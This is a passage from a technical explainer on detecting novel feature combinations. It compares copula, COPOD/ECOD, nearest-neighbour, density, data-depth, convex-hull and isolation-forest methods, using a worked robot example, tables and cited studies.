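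To score a new state, the detector computes −log c for each pair and expresses it relative to that pair's typical values in training. The overall score is the average of the few highest pair scores, and an operator who receives an alarm can see which pairs those are. In the robot's fast-and-narrow state, the detector would report the relation between speed and clearance, which is more informative than naming either feature alone. The detector also needs a separate range check, because copula densities leave out the single-feature distributions. An alarm on a conditional pair may point to the wrong relation, however. According to Nagler's review, a vine can show strong dependence between two conditionally independent features when the simplifying assumption fails.

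Pearson and colleagues also use labelled anomalies when fitting the model. They subtract a tenth of the anomalies' log-likelihood from that of the ordinary data, which favours models that give known anomalies a low density. They use other labelled examples for *conformal prediction*, which gives each state a list of one or both labels. It sets the thresholds so that the list contains the true label at least 90% of the time for ordinary states, and at least 90% of the time for anomalous ones. The guarantee covers anomalies that resemble the labelled ones, but not a new kind of fault.

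The first of the detector's two test datasets, *Wilt*, consists of satellite image segments described by five colour and texture features, with diseased trees as the anomalies. The ordinary and anomalous segments overlap almost completely in plots of the original features, but their percentiles follow different patterns. The second dataset contains hourly water levels from four sensors in an Italian sewer network. One sensor's readings stopped following the others' but stayed within their ordinary range, so the fault is a real case of joint novelty. The table shows the percentage of test cases with each outcome, first with the penalty for known anomalies and then without it.

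| Test cases | Correct label only | Wrong label only | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilt, 228 ordinary | 66 / 79 | 10 / 11 | 24 / 10 |
| Wilt, 77 diseased | 87 / 84 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 9 |
| Sewer, 256 ordinary | 75 / 45 | 8 / 11 | 17 / 43 |
| Sewer, 335 faulty | 81 / 73 | 10 / 7 | 9 / 20 |

The penalty made the sewer results much more decisive. On Wilt, it helped slightly with the diseased trees but left more than twice as many ordinary segments undecided. In the sewer network, three relations had clearly raised scores, including both unconditional pairs that contained the faulty sensor, so an operator could have identified that sensor.

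About one ordinary case in ten still received only the anomalous label, which would be a high false-alarm rate for continuous monitoring. Pearson and colleagues did not test rival detectors, so any advantage over simpler joint methods such as the Mahalanobis distance is unknown. The sewer test also probably provides less evidence than its 591 readings suggest, because readings from neighbouring hours tend to be similar.

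### COPOD and ECOD

*COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the best-known detector with "copula" in its name, leaves out the dependence between features. It starts from Sklar's theorem and is meant to estimate a state's *tail probability*, the chance of a state at least as extreme on every feature. The direct estimate is the share of training states that are at or below the new state on every feature. With many features, this share is almost always close to zero.

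COPOD replaces the joint probability with the product of the separate probabilities for each feature. The two are equal only if the features are independent, in which case the copula contains no information. The rest of the method uses one feature at a time. COPOD sums the negative logarithms of each feature's probability of a lower value, does the same for higher values, and computes a third sum using each feature's longer tail, as measured by skewness. The largest of the three sums is the score.

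The robot's features are symmetric, and each has a probability of 0.067 of exceeding its value in the fast-and-wide state, so that state's score is −2 log 0.067, or 5.4. In the fast-and-narrow state, one feature is high and the other low, so each sum contains one large term and one small one, and the score is 2.8. COPOD therefore ranks the ordinary fast-and-wide state as more novel than the new fast-and-narrow combination.

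Restoring the dependence would not be enough to correct this. The true probability of a state at least as fast and at least as wide is 4.4%, ten times the product of the separate probabilities, so using it would lower the fast-and-wide score to 3.1. But the fast-and-narrow score would stay at 2.7, because COPOD measures only how often all features are lower or all are higher. The probability of a higher speed together with a lower clearance, which would reveal the fast-and-narrow state, is less than one in a trillion. If speed had a longer upper tail and clearance a longer lower tail, the third sum would use this combination, but if it still multiplied the separate probabilities, the two states would only tie at about 5.4.

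ECOD, a later detector from largely the same team, uses the same three sums and has the same weakness. In *ECOD*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) no longer present the method as a copula model, and they call independence a strong assumption. They also note that checking every combination of upper and lower tails would mean 2ᵈ cases, one for each corner of the box. On 29 of the 30 datasets that both papers use, the two detectors have the same AUROC to within rounding.

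One advantage of these methods is that their running time grows only in proportion to the number of states times the number of features. COPOD scored a million states with 10,000 features in about an hour and a half on an ordinary laptop. The methods also have no settings to tune, which matters when an engineer has no labelled anomalies to tune them on. The output is easy to read because each feature's contribution to the score is a separate number. For one malignant sample in a breast cancer dataset, three of the nine features, including the uniformity of cell size, stood out in a plot of these contributions.

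COPOD also did well in its authors' tests, with the highest average AUROC of 10 detectors on the 30 datasets. It scored 82.5, ahead of isolation forest at 80.9 and separate histograms at 79.7, and came first on 12 of the datasets. In a later comparison on 47 datasets, *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) puts COPOD at 74.8 and ECOD at 74.4, both a little below isolation forest.

The ECOD paper attributes such results to the fact that an outlier is unlikely to resemble normal points on every feature. In its case studies, the method worked best where outliers lay in the tail of at least one feature, and worse where they were mixed in with the normal points. The faulty sewer sensor and the diseased trees in the Wilt data are outliers of the second kind. On Wilt, *Towards a Unified Framework of Clustering-based Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 33 for COPOD and 36 for ECOD, so both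 usually scored diseased trees as more ordinary than the rest. For future work, the ECOD paper suggests using vine copulas to find groups of strongly related features and estimating a joint distribution within each group.

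## How far do nearest-neighbour and density methods reach as features multiply?

The Mahalanobis distance fits one ellipsoid to the training data, and a vine copula fits a formula to every pair of features. Nearest-neighbour and density methods make weaker assumptions. They compare a new state with the training states around it, so they can follow data of almost any shape if there are enough training states nearby, but there often aren't enough when the data has many features.

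### Scores that follow the shape of the data

Suppose a second robot circles a charging station at a distance of 2 metres. Its two features are its east–west and north–south positions relative to the station, and the training data are 100 states evenly spaced around the ring. A new state puts the robot at the station, at (0, 0). Both coordinates ranged from −2 to +2 in training and passed through 0, so a range check accepts the state. The Mahalanobis distance makes the station look more typical than any training state, because the training mean is the centre of the ring, so D² is 0 at the station and 2 everywhere on the ring.

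The *k-nearest-neighbour score* is the distance from a new state to its k-th nearest training state. With k = 5, no state on the ring scores above 0.31 metres, while the station scores 2 metres. The score also works for the cautious robot. With 1,000 training states and k = 5, the fast-and-wide state would typically score about 0.12 and the fast-and-narrow state about 1.45.

Setting k above 1 protects against isolated errors. If one faulty training record is fast and narrow, the next such state has a neighbour at distance 0, but its fifth-nearest neighbour is still far away. This protection fails when errors are repeated. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 anomaly detectors and tested the effect of duplicating anomalies in the data. With six copies of each anomaly, the median AUROC of the detectors that use no labels fell by 16%.

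The nearest-neighbour score has trouble when some parts of the training data are denser than others. Suppose ordinary states are about 0.05 from their neighbours in one cluster and about 0.5 in another. A new state 0.3 from the dense cluster is clearly unusual there, but it scores lower than the ordinary states of the loose cluster. No single threshold can catch it without raising false alarms on those states. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, use this problem to introduce the *local outlier factor* (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues proposed in 2000. LOF compares the density around a state with the density around its neighbours:

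1. For each of the state's k nearest training states, take the distance to it or that neighbour's own k-th-neighbour distance, whichever is larger.
2. Divide 1 by the average of these distances to get the state's local density.
3. Divide the average local density of the k neighbours by the state's own local density.

The result is close to 1 for ordinary states in both clusters and about 0.3/0.05 = 6 for the new state.

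A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump on every training state and averages the bumps:

f̂(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

Here n is the number of training states, d is the number of features and K is the shape of the bump. According to Sheather (2004), K is usually symmetric with a single peak. The *bandwidth* h sets the width of the bumps, and the estimated density depends heavily on it. For the robot on the ring, with bell-shaped bumps and a bandwidth of 0.3 metres, the estimated density on the ring is about 270 million times the density at the station. With a bandwidth of 2 metres, the bumps overlap in the middle, and the estimated density is higher at the station than on the ring.

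### How much data a density estimate needs

All these methods rely on training states close to the new one. If data are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them spans 10% of each feature's range when there are two features and 63% when there are ten. Data from such a wide neighbourhood reveal little about conditions at its centre.

Silverman's *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) calculates how many samples an accurate density estimate requires in a favourable case. The data are normally distributed, the bandwidth is optimal, and the estimate only has to be accurate at the centre, where the data are densest. Accurate here means a mean squared error below a tenth of the squared true density, or a typical error of about 32% of the true density.

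| Features | Side of a cube holding 1% of evenly spread data | Samples needed at the centre of a normal density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4 |
| 2 | 10% | 19 |
| 3 | 22% | 67 |
| 5 | 40% | 768 |
| 8 | 56% | 43,700 |
| 10 | 63% | 842,000 |

The growth comes from a conflict over the bandwidth. Wide bumps blur the density, which gives an error proportional to h². Narrow bumps leave few training states within reach, about n hᵈ of them, so the variance is proportional to 1/(n hᵈ). The mean squared error is therefore roughly

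a h⁴ + b/(n hᵈ),

where a and b don't depend on n or h. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives this expression in a slightly different notation. The best h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), which gives the rate from the previous section, here as a squared error proportional to n^(−4/(d+4)). Reducing the squared error to a tenth then takes 18 times as much data with one feature and about 3,200 times as much with ten.

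The lecture notes *The curse of dimensionality* use this rate to compare sample sizes. An accuracy that takes 100 samples with one feature takes about six times as many with three and over 600 times as many with eight. But this comparison assumes the constants are equal in all dimensions, and differences between them can change the result greatly. Starting from Silverman's 4 samples for one feature, the rate alone would give 28 samples for eight features, while the table gives 43,700.

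A better estimator can't avoid the problem in general. According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), no estimator's worst-case error shrinks faster than n^(−2r/(2r+d)), where n is the number of samples, d the number of features and r the smoothness of the density. The textbook adds that kernel estimates are this slow for almost every density, and so advises against them in high dimensions. *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard, 2021) tested a more refined kernel method on 100,000 simulated samples. When every feature mattered, the method had difficulty giving good estimates beyond five dimensions.

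The density estimate does not have to be this accurate for a detector, which only has to score novel states above ordinary ones. The true density of the fast-and-wide state is nearly two billion times that of the fast-and-narrow state, so a 32% error would be harmless. With many features, however, the estimate can be close to zero for new ordinary states too, because they also have no training states nearby.

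Nearest-neighbour and density methods can work much better with many features if the data lie near a curve or surface with few dimensions. Suppose the robot on the ring had 98 more sensors whose readings depended only on its position. The training states would still lie on a closed curve, and 100 training states could still cover it fairly densely if the readings changed smoothly with position. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (2025) proves that a kernel estimate converges to the true density on sets made up of such low-dimensional pieces, provided its normalisation accounts for their dimension.

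### When all distances become similar

With many features, "near" and "far" may also lose their meaning. The standard reference is *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999), which considers the distance D from a random new point to a random data point. If the variance of D², divided by the square of the mean of D², shrinks to zero as features are added, the farthest data point ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. The same holds if D² is replaced by any other positive power of D.

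When features are independent and have equal spread, the distances between states become relatively more alike as features are added. For d independent standard normal features, the squared distance between two states averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The standard deviation is as large as the average for two features but only 14% of it for 100. Beyer and colleagues measured the effect on a million uniformly distributed points and found that the farthest point from a query point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest with one feature, but only four times as far with 20.

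Correlation between features doesn't necessarily stop distances from becoming similar. Beyer and colleagues also generated data in which each feature was half the previous one plus fresh noise, and the distances became similar almost as fast as with independent features. But when they placed all points on a flat plane, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest stayed about as large as for one or two features, even with 100 coordinates. They name clustered data as another exception, provided the new point falls inside a cluster.

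Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse, that distances can't become similar unless this relative variance shrinks to zero. They showed that when a few hidden factors drive many features, each with its own noise, distances stay distinct as long as the factors' total contribution grows at least as fast as the number of features. For example, if one normally distributed factor affects every feature equally, the relative variance of a state's squared length approaches 2 without noise, and 0.5 if the noise in each feature is as strong as the factor. For independent normal features it is 2/d, or 0.02 with 100 features. Durrant and Kabán say a key cause of the problem is having many features that contain only noise.

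However, similar distances between ordinary states do not necessarily hinder novelty detection. Zimek and colleagues placed one outlier among 100,000 normally distributed points, two standard deviations above the mean on every feature, and varied the number of features. The outlier became more distinct as features were added, so they concluded that the concentration of distances is itself "not the main problem". With d features, the squared distance between the outlier and an ordinary state averages 5d, compared with 2d between two ordinary states. With two features, this gap of 3d is 1.5 times the standard deviation of the squared distance between ordinary states. With 100 features, it is more than ten times that standard deviation.

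### How ordinary features hide a broken combination

That outlier was unusual on every feature. Zimek and colleagues also ran a test with the number of features fixed at 100 and the outlier unusual on only some of them. They warn that irrelevant features can mask such an outlier. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, published the same year, they complain that people group this problem with distance concentration under the name "curse of dimensionality".

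A new combination of two features is especially easy for other features to mask. The cautious robot might have 98 more features, such as battery voltage and motor temperature, all standardised, normally distributed and independent. The fast-and-narrow state has ordinary values for all 98. Its speed and clearance put it 2.12 away from the diagonal along which the training states lie, which adds about 4.5 to its squared distance from them. But the other features add 196 on average to the squared distance between any two states, with a standard deviation of 28. The state's nearest neighbours will therefore mostly be training states that resemble it on those 98 features, whatever their speed and clearance. A nearest-neighbour score would separate it from ordinary states little better than guessing would.

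The Mahalanobis distance remains effective with more features because it gives the broken relation ten times the weight, 45 instead of 4.5, but each irrelevant feature still raises the limit. The table adds 48 features to the earlier example, again with the exact covariance matrix and false alarms on 1% of ordinary states.

| Irrelevant features | 99% limit on D² | Average D², fast-and-narrow | Chance of an alarm |
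|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 45 | 100% |
| 8 | 23 | 53 | 100% |
| 48 | 76 | 93 | 97% |
| 98 | 136 | 143 | 68% |
| 998 | 1,107 | 1,043 | 8% |

More training data would not improve these figures, because they already assume the covariance is known exactly. The loss comes from summing the evidence over all features. Checking speed and clearance as a pair would still catch the state, but someone has to know which pair to check. Zimek and colleagues point out that different features may be relevant for different outliers, so one set of features chosen in advance may not be enough.

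Han and colleagues tested both situations on real datasets and on synthetic ones modelled on them. Among 14 detectors that use no labels, the k-nearest-neighbour score ranked first and LOF second on dependency outliers, the anomalies from the previous section whose features are independent of each other. These anomalies break every relation in the data at once, so the evidence adds up over many features. When they instead added random noise features, up to half of the total, the AUROC of detectors with few or no labels fell by up to 10%. Detectors trained on fully labelled anomalies lost at most 5%, because they could learn from the labels which features to ignore, but there are no such labels for a combination nobody has seen.

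### Nearest neighbours on the features of neural networks

Despite these results, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) showed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that a nearest-neighbour score can work well on the hundreds of features in a neural network's last layers. They divide each feature vector by its length, find the distance to the k-th nearest training vector, and set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass.

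Their first test used a network with 512 features, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with k = 50. Averaged over five sets of novel images, the nearest-neighbour method missed 29% of them, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was still better on three of the five sets, missing only 9% of the house numbers, while nearest neighbours missed 28%. But it missed 84% of a set of photographs of places, compared with 48% for nearest neighbours. The main advantage of nearest neighbours in this test was having no comparable failure.

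Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance performs poorly on the raw features of a standard network. It needs vectors of equal length and a compact feature space, which they produced with *contrastive learning*, a kind of training that pulls images of the same class together. This reduced the share of missed images to 11%, compared with 17% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same network. On the much larger ImageNet, the advantage over that detector was about 25 percentage points. The method thus succeeds where training has produced something close to the clusters that Beyer and colleagues named as an exception. Part of its lead over the plain Mahalanobis distance may come from equalising the vector lengths, which Müller and Hein later showed also helps the Mahalanobis distance.

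The method has to store every training vector. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 512, or about 26 million numbers, whereas a shared covariance matrix and ten class means take fewer than 140,000. Search speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Beyer and colleagues found that with ten or more dimensions, the index structures of the 1990s were often slower than scanning all the data. According to Sun and colleagues, modern approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images.

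More recent results are mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, including NNGuide, which uses nearest neighbours to adjust the classifier's confidence. On convolutional networks trained from scratch, NNGuide was often in the leading group, both for novel images that resembled the training data and for very different ones. On fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer type of network, scores based on reconstruction errors were more consistently in the leading group.

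Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried keeping only the large-variance directions of the features before computing each score. This improved NNGuide in most comparisons on the convolutional networks. For the robot, however, it would discard the direction that reveals the new combination.

### Why deep density models can prefer new data

Neural networks can also estimate a density directly, and they learn structure in images that kernel estimates miss. But they can assign novel images a higher density than familiar ones, so a check for low density can miss the novel images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and then gave them pictures of house numbers. All three assigned the house numbers a higher density than the photographs they had learned from. The same happened with other pairs of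 datasets, for example when a model trained on pictures of clothing received handwritten digits.

Nalisnick and colleagues analysed *flows*, models that turn data into random noise through reversible steps and can therefore calculate the density exactly. They traced the difference to the mean and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. To see how variance can have this effect, suppose the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image were independent and standard normal, and that novel images had the same averages but half the standard deviation. The novel images would lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest. Their log density would be 1,152 higher on average, which is 29 times the standard deviation of log density among ordinary images. A detector that flags only low-density images would miss nearly all of them.

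*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) later described the pattern in similar terms, saying that deep models tend to favour novel data that are "simpler" than the training data. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) disputes that models with a higher likelihood on their training data will detect novelty better, but accepts that a good approximation of the true distribution would give novel data a low density. This is too optimistic, because in the example with half the standard deviation the density is exactly right and the novel images still score higher.

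An upper limit on the density would catch the images in that example, just as a lower limit on D² catches states that are too close to the mean. But using both upper and lower limits can still miss a new combination if other features offset its effect. If the robot's 98 extra features varied a quarter less than in training, perhaps because the building is quieter, the D² of the fast-and-narrow state would average 45 + 98 × 0.75², or about 100, which is the average for ordinary states with 100 features.

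## What do data depth and the convex hull say about outlying points?

Density estimates need training states close to the new one, and there are too few of these when there are many features. *Data depth* instead measures how central a state is in the whole cloud of training data, so a state with low depth is outlying. It doesn't assume a formula for the cloud's shape.

### Halfspace depth

John Tukey proposed the best-known version in 1975. Draw a line through a state (a plane if there are three features) and find the share of the training data on one side, including the line itself. The *halfspace depth* is the smallest share that any such line can give:

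HD(x) = min over all directions u of P(uᵀX ≥ uᵀx),

where X is a random training state. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi (2025), in *Data Depth as a Risk*, describe the same number as a classification error. It is the smallest share of the training data that ends up on the wrong side when a straight line has to separate the state from the data.

*Estimating Tukey Depth Using Incremental Quantile Estimators* (2020) explains that for normally distributed data, the line through a state that cuts off the smallest share of the data is the tangent to the ellipse of equal density there. The depth is then the chance that a standard normal value exceeds D, the state's Mahalanobis distance. For the cautious robot, D is 1.54 in the fast-and-wide state and 6.7 in the fast-and-narrow state, so the depths are 0.06 and about 10⁻¹¹. The line for the fast-and-narrow state separates states by the difference between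 speed and clearance. A line parallel to an axis uses only one feature, and the smallest share such a line can cut off is 0.067 for both states.

Zuo and Serfling (2000), in *General Notions of Statistical Depth Function*, list four properties that a depth should have:

1. It does not change when the features are rescaled or the axes are rotated or slanted.
2. It is highest at the centre, if the distribution has one.
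3. It never increases along a straight path away from the deepest point.
4. It approaches zero far from the data.

Halfspace depth has all four properties. The third prevents a depth function from detecting a hole in the middle of the data. Zuo and Serfling accepted this limitation because a score that follows separate clusters no longer ranks states from the centre outwards.

A point can have high depth even where there is no training data. For the robot that circles its charging station, each of the 100 training states on the ring has a depth of 0.01, while the station, where the robot never was, has a depth of 0.5. The point midway between two equal clusters would also have a depth of 0.5. *Some intriguing properties of Tukey's half-space depth* (2012) describes depth as a natural way to find outliers when its contours match those of the density.

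Castellanos and Mozharovskyi handle separate clusters by replacing the straight line with a more flexible classifier. On two clusters of 200 points each, a support vector machine with a curved boundary gave high depth to both centres and low depth to the space between them. This flexibility must be limited, because a classifier that can isolate any point gives every point a depth of zero.

### States outside the hull

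The *convex hull* is the smallest set without dents or holes that contains all the training states. For two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If a new state is outside the hull, some line separates it from all the training data, so its depth, calculated from that data, is exactly zero. A speed of +1.5 with a clearance of −1.5 would typically have a depth of zero, the same as a speed of +3 with a clearance of −3. With 1,000 training states, about 1.1% of the cautious robot's new ordinary states would also have a depth of zero.

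Some researchers extend halfspace depth beyond the hull with extreme value theory, which models how quickly the tails of a distribution thin out. *Polar Depth for Potentially Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) compared one such extension with a new depth on simulated samples of 200 points, half of them anomalies in the tail. The new depth did better at most false alarm rates. In the bulk of the data, where no extension is needed, it was only slightly better than ordinary halfspace depth.

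Exact depth also becomes slow to compute as features are added. According to *Anomaly detection using data depth* (Mozharovskyi and Valla, 2022), the most efficient exact algorithm takes time proportional to nᵈ⁻¹ log n for n training states and d features. With 1,000 training states, going from two features to five multiplies the computing time by a billion.

### Projection depth and spatial depth

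*Projection depth* also uses every direction, but it measures how far out the state is instead of counting the states beyond it. Along each direction, it divides the distance between the state and the median of the training data by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a minority of bad records hardly affects. If the largest ratio is O, the depth is 1/(1 + O). The depth never reaches zero, so it can rank distant states. The fast-and-narrow state scores 0.091, and a state twice as far out in the same direction scores 0.048.

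*Spatial depth* takes less computation because it needs no search over directions. It is 1 minus the length of the average of arrows of length 1 pointing from the state towards each training state. The arrows cancel out at the centre, giving a depth of 1, and point in nearly the same direction far outside, giving a depth near 0. However, spatial depth lacks the first of the four properties and depends on how the features are scaled. The table gives the depths for the cautious robot, calculated from the exact distribution.

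| Measure | Fast-and-wide | Fast-and-narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest depth on a single feature | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Halfspace depth | 0.06 | 0.00000000001 |
| Projection depth | 0.30 | 0.091 |
| Spatial depth | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Spatial depth after rotating and rescaling with the covariance matrix | 0.25 | 0.011 |

Spatial depth barely separates the two states unless it uses the covariance matrix. It then needs the same covariance estimate as the Mahalanobis distance and has the same problems.

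Mozharovskyi and Valla simulated a production line on which two measurements describe each item. Limits on the separate measurements caught three of four anomalies and missed the fourth, which was unusual only in combination. An ellipse based on the Mahalanobis distance caught all four when it was fitted to 500 normal items. Early in production, when there were only 25 items, four of them anomalous, the anomalies stretched the ellipse so much that all four fell inside it, but projection depth still caught them.

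Halfspace depth is less useful when anomalies are clustered. In another simulation, Mozharovskyi and Valla used 90 normal points and 10 anomalies placed close together. A suitable threshold on projection depth separated the two groups, but no threshold on halfspace depth did. A point inside the cluster has other anomalies on every side, so its halfspace depth can be higher than that of a normal point at the edge of the data.

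In tests with 10 and 20 features, projection depth also found every anomaly even when 45% of the training data were anomalous, while an autoencoder failed in most cases once that share exceeded 10%. But all the anomalies were at least one and a half times as far from the origin as the farthest normal point, so the tests show that projection depth tolerates bad training data but not that it can detect a subtle new combination of features.

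When projection depth flags a state, it also gives the direction in which that state is most unusual. For the most anomalous point in the 100-point simulation, that direction was (0.863, −0.505), almost exactly the direction in which Mozharovskyi and Valla had shifted the anomalies. For the fast-and-narrow state, it would be speed minus clearance.

Exact projection depth also appears to take exponential time, so software tries a limited number of directions. With two features, it is easy to find a direction that exposes the fast-and-narrow state, because about 27% of random directions put it at least three standard deviations from the mean. If the robot has 48 more features, all exactly average in that state, fewer than one random direction in a hundred trillion puts it that far out.

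Software therefore has to search for good directions instead of choosing them at random. Mozharovskyi and Valla tested this on 1,000 points, 5% of them anomalies shifted in the direction in which normal data vary least. With 10 features, a search that concentrated on promising directions found all the anomalies after trying 200 directions per point, which took less than 20 seconds for the whole dataset. With 50 features, random directions failed. An optimising search did better and could shorten the list of cases that a person has to check, but it still could not isolate the anomalies.

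### The convex hull as a test of extrapolation

The hull can also serve as a detector by itself, raising an alarm for every state outside it. For one feature, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest training value. For several features, it always fits inside the box and excludes empty corners such as the fast-and-narrow one.

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, made this test practical for political scientists, who often use a fitted model to predict what would happen under other conditions. Constructing the hull is hopeless with many features, because its number of faces can grow as n^(d/2). King and Zeng avoid constructing it. A state x is inside the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of training states,

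x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1,

and standard linear programming software can determine within seconds whether such weights exist.

They applied the test to the effect of democracy, a common question in their field. In data on 5,814 country-years, they changed every full democracy into an autocracy and every autocracy into a full democracy, and kept the other variables at their real values. Only 28.4% of the altered cases were inside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside, because no real autocracy resembled Canada closely enough. A range check would have passed all 5,814 cases, since every value in them had occurred in the real data.

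King and Zeng justify the test with a proof about distance. If two models agree at a central point X* of the data, and their predictions change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance, then their predictions at a new state x can differ by at most (L₁ + L₂) times the distance from x to X*. The hull is only a convenient stand-in for that distance, and King and Zeng warn that a state can lie inside it in a region with no data. So they also calculate the Gower distance, which averages the differences between two states over all features, each as a fraction of the feature's range. About a quarter of the data were within 0.1 of a hypothetical fully democratic Hungary in 1989, but almost none were that close to a hypothetical fully democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996.

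*Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* answers critics of convex hull checks by arguing that a researcher who is unsure of the model's form should measure the risk from the data rather than assume there is none.

With yes/no features, a range check may accept every combination, while the convex hull test accepts only those that occurred in training. This is because each combination is a corner of a cube, and no corner is a weighted average of the others.

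The convex hull test can work better on data that mix categories and numbers. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine medical training data with patients aged 25 to 60, in which the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient passes the range checks for both features but is outside the hull.

### Is prediction with many features always extrapolation?

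Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 features, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) made a similar point, explaining that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary.

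Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 features that a pretrained neural network computes for each image, then counted how many test images were inside the hull of the training images. The test images were ordinary ones from the same collections as the training images.

| Images | Training images | Inside the hull, 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
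| Handwritten digits | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 30 features, a hull test would thus raise a false alarm on 99% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. If the training set is small, the hull can miss even the centre of the data. By Wendel's theorem, the hull of 100 training states with 50 features contains the true average state only half the time if the states follow a symmetric distribution such as the normal.

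More data can't realistically solve this. With 100 features, a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull of even 10¹³ points if all the points are spread evenly in a ball. The hull of n points is covered by n smaller balls, each with a diameter running from the centre of the large ball to one of the points. None has more than half the large ball's radius, so in d dimensions they fill at most n/2ᵈ of its volume, or about 10⁻¹⁷ here. The threshold in a theorem cited by Balestriero and colleagues is therefore far too low. It has a new point almost surely falling inside the hull once there are more than 2^(d/2)/d samples, which is about 10¹³ for 100 features.

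The problem remains even when the data follow a simple curve. The robot on the ring has only two features, and a single number gives its position on the ring. Yet every new position between two training states is outside the hull, by up to 1 millimetre, because straight lines between training states cut across the inside of the ring. The hull test would flag all these positions but accept the charging station. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves more generally that with two or more features, the hull of a finite sample can miss nearly all of a distribution, however large the sample.

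Bonnasse-Gahot disputes the conclusion that neural networks always extrapolate. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), he trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, then used an autoencoder to compress the 128 features of their last hidden layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy, and in this compressed space most test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

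The two sides agree on the geometry but differ over the space in which to apply the test. Balestriero and colleagues caution that compression can make extrapolation look like interpolation. Each corner of a high-dimensional cube is outside the hull of the others, but when they reduced the corners to two dimensions with eight popular methods, all eight lost this information. Compression can also hide unfamiliar states from a novelty detector. If the ring were reduced to the robot's angle around the station, new positions on the ring would pass, but so would positions inside or outside it at a familiar angle. The detector would also have to check how well the compressed values reproduce the original state, as SPE does in process monitoring.

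Bonnasse-Gahot also found no obvious relation between a network's accuracy and the share of test images inside the hull, but an image's closeness to the training data did predict whether the network would classify it correctly. Yousefzadeh and Cao stress that a state outside the hull is not necessarily out of distribution, and they recommend reporting how far outside it is and in which direction. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses enlarging the hull by a margin. A margin of 1 millimetre would admit all new positions on the ring, but the station would still pass because it is inside the hull.

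The argument about hulls therefore does not apply to detectors that measure distance from the training data. A new position on the ring is at most 6 centimetres from the nearest training state, while the station is 2 metres from the nearest one. With 100 independent normal features, practically every ordinary state is outside the hull of any realistic training set, and the hull has no threshold to adjust. An engineer can still set a limit on D² that only 1% of ordinary states exceed.

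## Do isolation forests see combinations?

Convex hulls and data depth describe the training data as a whole. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced a method that instead cuts the data at random and counts the cuts needed to separate a state from the others. A state that differs from the rest usually takes far fewer cuts to separate than one in a dense region.

### Counting random cuts

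Hîji, in *Anomaly Detection Isolation Forest*, gives the standard steps and settings:

1. Draw a random subsample of 256 training states.
2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a random cut between its lowest and highest values in the subsample.
3. Send the states below the cut to one branch and the rest to the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each branch, using only the states still in it, until every state is alone or the tree is eight cuts deep.
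5. Build 100 trees this way, each from its own subsample.

To score a new state, the detector follows the cuts down each tree and counts them. This count is the state's depth, h. If the path ends in a branch that still holds several training states, the detector adds the number of cuts that separating them would take on average. The score is

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n,

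where E[h] is the average depth over all trees, n is the size of the subsample, and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The average depth in a tree of n states is c(n), about 10.2 for 256 states. A state of average depth therefore scores 0.5, and one that is alone almost at once scores close to 1.

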